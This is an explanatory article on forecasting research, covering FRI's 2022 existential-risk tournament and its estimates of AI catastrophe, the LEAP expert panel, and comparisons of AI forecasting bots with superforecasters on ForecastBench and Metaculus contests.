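In June 2021, the same researchers tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would resolve within weeks, about topics such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned online participants to three groups and analysed 1,284 people's answers. The accuracy group could win $100 for accurate forecasts, the reciprocal scoring group could win it for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the control group could win it by lottery. On the main measure, in which lower is better, the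 median participant scored −0.53 in the accuracy group, −0.52 in the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which also covered participants' stated uncertainty, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

So people worked about as hard to match a skilled panel as to match reality. But the experiment scored people against a separate panel, so it did not test two groups trying to predict each other. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this design is closer to another method, in which a good estimate stands in for the outcome. Because the superforecasters were good at questions of this kind, matching them was nearly the same task as being right.

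Reciprocal scoring can also address questions that will never resolve, such as how many lives a policy would save. Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen strong forecasters to estimate American Covid deaths with and without each of 13 policies, assuming the government introduced the policy immediately. That assumption matters because governments are more likely to order people to wear masks when a pandemic is bad. Without it, a forecaster who thinks masks save lives might still expect more deaths in a world with a mask mandate. The two teams largely agreed, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had chosen differently.

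### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is chief scientist, applied these ideas in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were domain experts and half were superforecasters. FRI counts 172 questions and others count 59, probably because many questions covered several dates.

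The tournament had four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up of either experts or superforecasters. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate, after which everyone could submit new forecasts. FRI paid participants for accuracy, using reciprocal scoring on the long-run questions, and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

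A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These are FRI's median estimates for 2100, and in the rows on AI the experts are those who specialised in it:

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

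The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, almost twice their estimate for one caused by AI, but they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) adds that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile the world is in general.

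The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that gives existential risk unusual attention, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already worried about such risks may have been more willing to spend months discussing them.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate FRI survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question used odds and different examples. An FRI employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

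Participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of every risk. If reciprocal scoring identifies good judges of the distant future, this supports the sceptics. But it may only identify people who know what their peers think, and nobody will know which it does until long-run questions resolve.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Participants had money at stake and months to argue, but neither side changed the other's views much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they had little fear of soon being embarrassed by the outcome. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

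The first of these patterns has an innocent explanation, since someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive after 2050 will also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The expected timing of the danger does not as easily explain why the worried participants misjudged their peers.

Several participants blamed the format. They debated in written comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. A superforecaster complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions when a few central disagreements deserved most of the time. According to a commenter on FRI's announcement, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so some groups lost much of their expertise.

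A follow-up project makes lack of effort a less convincing explanation for the disagreement. FRI brought together 22 people from two camps, one giving extinction from AI by 2100 about a 25% chance and the other about 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. By the end they largely understood each other's arguments, but the gap barely narrowed. They also looked for questions resolving by 2030 that might settle the matter, but estimated that the best of these would on average close only about one percentage point of the gap.

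Despite their different headline numbers, both camps thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work. The worried camp gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of terrible outcomes within the next thousand years that included extinction and the loss of half the population. Much of their dispute was about how soon such outcomes might occur.

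### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported the results. Both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

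| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results probably stem from a single surprise, the rapid improvement of language models after 2022. Counted as one event, they favour the experts by a factor of two to four. If they were independent, the combined outcome would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

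Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in AI, which made their forecasts more accurate in that field.

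Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat either a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend, much as the experts in *Expert Political Judgment* struggled against simple rules. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

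FRI had hoped to learn whether the best short-run forecasters were more worried or more sceptical about long-run risk. It found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk, but a modest link would have been hard to detect with only 38 questions and with participants' accuracy varying partly by luck.

The AI results give more reason to distrust superforecasters' dates for AI than their estimates of extinction risk, and they do not show that those estimates were too low. Someone who expected slower progress on mathematics tests was wrong about how soon AI would become capable, but extinction also requires capable AI to become dangerous and people to fail to stop it. In the follow-up project, the two camps gave similar forecasts for powerful AI by 2100 but still differed 250-fold on extinction. More evidence on the dates will come in 2030, when a question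 resolves on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

Some participants doubted that the forecasts deserved much weight. One wrote that FRI had apparently counted him as a superforecaster although he was not one, and that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. Another recalled people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. These are anecdotes from a few groups. The participants' wide lead over the public suggests that most of them took the short-run questions seriously, but good scores on hydrogen prices do not show that they understood the arguments about AI.

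### Forecasts that waited 25 years

Direct evidence on long-range forecasting skill is rare because it requires forecasts collected decades ago. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. He scored their forecasts in 2023 with Christopher Karvetski, Ville Satopää and Kevin Chen. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons, which shows that knowledge can still help after many years. They had no such lead on borders, where accuracy fell faster as the time horizon lengthened.

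Both subjects change slowly, which makes them easier to forecast than most political questions. The result also depends on a few events. The researchers calculated that the specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Knowing which countries are close to building a bomb is also easier than judging a technology that does not yet exist, so the study gives only limited support to the XPT's experts on AI.

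### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI's next large project covers only AI and collects forecasts much more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions every month. FRI launched the panel, known as LEAP, in November 2025. It has no persuasion stage, and its questions cover the next year or two as well as 2030 and 2040. FRI also surveys superforecasters and the public. The second round, described in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

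The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) can track whether people change their minds as AI develops by questioning the same people again. The panel's eighth round was the first to repeat a question from the original round, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) appears not to have published accuracy scores for the panel yet, but a few forecasts can already be checked against results. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between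 them. The jump was smaller than the percentages suggest, but the experts had still expected it to take five years.

The panel's experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites a shorter-range forecast as an example of forecasters underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of these problems that year.

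## AI systems as contestants: ForecastBench and the Metaculus bot tournaments

Since 2024, two organisations have run tournaments that compare AI systems with people. FRI's ForecastBench sets 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks, and developers upload a probability for each. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests for bots, programs that research a question and submit a forecast without human help. Most bots use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the main contest repeats every four months with $50,000 in prizes. In spring 2026, Metaculus released a question every two hours and closed each one after 90 minutes.

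### Why the questions have to be live

Testing a model on questions that have already resolved would be much quicker, but its training data may contain the answers. The training data of a model trained in 2025 includes coverage of the 2024 American presidential election, and telling the model to ignore this does not help. A Metaculus review of research up to May 2026 cites an experiment in which models could not convincingly simulate ignorance of an outcome. Answers can also leak through search. Developers can limit results to pages published before the forecast date, but search engines sometimes get dates wrong.

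Such leaks may explain some early claims that AI could forecast as well as people. Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for their system on 177 resolved questions, on the 0 to 1 scale, against 0.0952 for a human crowd. But the system had scored 0.0999 before they recalibrated its forecasts, and they did not recalibrate the crowd's. The result also did not hold on a different set of questions.

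In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) more carefully tested a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It scored 0.108 on resolved ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters. They found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. They also tested it on 64 live market questions, too few to show whether it did better or worse than the market.

Developers still practise on resolved questions because they get immediate feedback. The company FutureSearch did most of the work on its bot this way, according to its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), but it treats live contests as the real test.

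### Inside a forecasting system

The company Cassi entered one of the most successful systems on ForecastBench. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe an early version in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. It first broke each question into sub-questions. If the question were whether a government will fall by June, for example, the sub-questions might be when the next confidence vote is due and whether any coalition partner has threatened to leave. The system then wrote search queries, retrieved recent pages and discarded irrelevant ones. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, made forecasts, and another model read their reasoning and chose a probability. If the question came from a prediction platform and this probability was far from the market price, a model reviewed the forecast and could change it. This last step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01.

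The sub-questions resemble the decision trees in the GJP's scenario training, and using several models resembles its pooling of many people's forecasts. Pooling helps less when models make the same mistakes, so some developers add xAI's Grok, whose forecasts differ more from the other models' forecasts.

Choosing the final probability is hard to automate. When Alur and colleagues asked a model to read several forecasts and merge them, it gave outliers too much weight and did worse than a simple average. They got better results from a supervisor model that looked for disagreements between the forecasts and searched for facts that might settle them.

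Their system then adjusts the result with a method called Platt scaling:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

When $b = 0$, this is the GJP's extremizing formula, but Alur and colleagues use it for a different reason. Language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, sometimes 60% where 85% would be right. Cassi skips this step because it found that newer models are already well calibrated.

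Simpler systems can also do well. xAI gave Grok the question and some search tools, averaged eight of its forecasts, and tied with Cassi on the leaderboard in January 2026.

### How ForecastBench compares people with AI

Each ForecastBench round draws half its questions from datasets and half from prediction platforms, and the two halves count equally in the scoring. Templates turn series of figures into the dataset questions, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its monthly average over the past year. The platform questions include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

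*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected forecasts from superforecasters and members of the public on 200 questions. The superforecaster baseline is the median forecast of 39 people, who answered once, in July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, which may be easier or harder, so FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty.

On a market question, the adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates this for the 57 market questions from the 2024 round that had resolved by August 2026. The superforecasters' median scored 0.083 and the market price scored 0.100, so the adjusted score was −0.017, where lower is better.

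Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them, adjusting for how well those forecasters do on other questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so FRI had to compare them through other models that had answered some questions from each set.

The leaderboard now converts these results into a Brier Index,

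$$100\,(1 - \sqrt{B}),$$

where $B$ is the adjusted score plus the average difficulty of all the questions. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets about 50. The average difficulty changes as questions resolve, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and outcomes had barely changed.

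### From a clear gap to a statistical tie

In October 2025, superforecasters were still more accurate than the best model, GPT-4.5. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5 in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Models had already overtaken the public, whose median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year.

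AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions, the first time a named entrant had done so. By autumn, the best AI system had an overall index of 68.8, compared with 68.9 for the superforecasters, according to Harford.

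The systems described as "indistinguishable" from superforecasters had a range of results. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which means that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would lead by at least the observed margin about 41% of the time by chance. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is weak evidence that superforecasters were still better.

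FRI said its results were more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It also warned that the statistical link to the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Harford wrote in October that FRI was still gathering new human forecasts.

### Good Judgment's objections

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that FRI compared improving AI systems with a "frozen human baseline" from superforecasters who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that AI has caught up, but its objections still deserve an answer.

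The lack of teamwork matters because GJP teams did much better than people working alone. But the baseline is the median of 39 forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a single person's forecast, as a reader of *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out. The lack of updating is less of a handicap because AI systems also forecast each market question only once, but it means ForecastBench doesn't measure a skill that helped superforecasters in the IARPA tournament.

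AI may also benefit from luck. FRI tests many systems every two weeks, and a superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* noted that one system would eventually pass the human score by chance.

Good Judgment also asks whether the leading systems make their own forecasts or copy the market. ForecastBench gives entrants a market price from about ten days before the deadline. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. FRI's own test models, which cannot search the news, had a median index on market questions of 68.1 with the prices and 51.5 without them.

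The superforecasters also saw market prices, and copying those prices cannot by itself explain Cassi's result. Dominus calculated that always submitting the price shown would score 70.9 on market questions. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date. Only Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) seemed to beat it, and neither result is significant after correcting for 527 tests.

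Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi need no correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark, but less convincing for Cassi, because FRI singled it out for doing well on much of the same data.

Good Judgment's other evidence comes from a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market, but its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. But the test started in November 2024 and covered little more than a dozen decisions, and being surer of one correct answer is weak evidence of better judgment.

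### Professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by giving people and bots the same new questions. Each season it hires ten professionals with strong records on the site. In spring 2026 they had three days to answer each of 99 questions and could discuss them, which addresses Good Judgment's complaint about forecasters working alone. Bots answered in the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the opposing team by their results on other questions, so that a lucky run on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team.

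On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus takes the median forecast of each team and looks at the probability it gave to what happened. The bot team's score is

$$100 \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}.$$

When the bots give an event a 70% chance and the professionals give it 80%, the bots score −13.4 if it happens and 100 ln(0.30/0.20), or 40.5, if it does not. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

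| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The bots then scored −0.26 in summer 2026, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). An average of −20.03 means the bots typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of one per cent.

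The summer p-value was 0.935, so if the teams were equally skilled, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 93.5% of the time. A gap of 0.26 with that p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6.5 to 6, so either the professionals or the bots could still have a modest advantage. Treating such results as ties is risky, because the professionals' lead in the fourth quarter of 2024 was not significant either, but they won clearly in the next two quarters. The improvement since mid-2025 is much more certain, because the intervals for that season and spring 2026 are far apart.

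Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer. Adding weak bots to the team doesn't help. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The professionals may use AI in their research, so the contest is not strictly between people and machines.

### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete on about fifty questions. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer cup still under way, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but says these results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

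With so few questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* found that only two of the humans in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. One of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th.

### Sooner than most forecasters expected

In 2025, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it within one or two. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend on ForecastBench and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Four months before the projected date, FRI announced that AI had likely reached parity.

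In February 2026, FRI used its expert panel to ask when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. These dates now look late, although AI would have to beat the superforecasters, not just match them, and Harford's figures still had the superforecasters a tenth of a point ahead. Many of the superforecasters also thought the benchmark's design would be a major reason for any early AI win.

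The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance causes most of the remaining error. Their prediction is still unresolved. A tie is consistent with it, and only a clear and lasting lead for AI would refute it.

### Questions the contests leave out

Most of the results so far come from questions that resolved within months. ForecastBench includes some that run for years, but those cannot affect the rankings until they resolve. Half of its market questions are also nearly settled, with prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

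Good Judgment argues that AI will struggle where data are sparse and conditions are changing, which is often when clients want a forecast. De Neufville now thinks human judgment matters less than he used to think, because people often rely on it when they have no time to do research. Preseen's bot, for instance, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. But that information was available, though hard to find, so the example is weak evidence of how AI would do on questions where nobody has good data.

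Decision makers often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. FRI found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. FRI is preparing a new test.

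Even a good conditional forecast may not show a decision's effect. For example, deaths can be higher under a mask mandate even if the mandate saves lives. FRI is using the strategy game Freeciv to test whether AI can forecast such effects. Researchers can reload a saved position as often as they like, change one decision and see what follows. However, a model that has learned the game's fixed rules may still be wrong about a real election.
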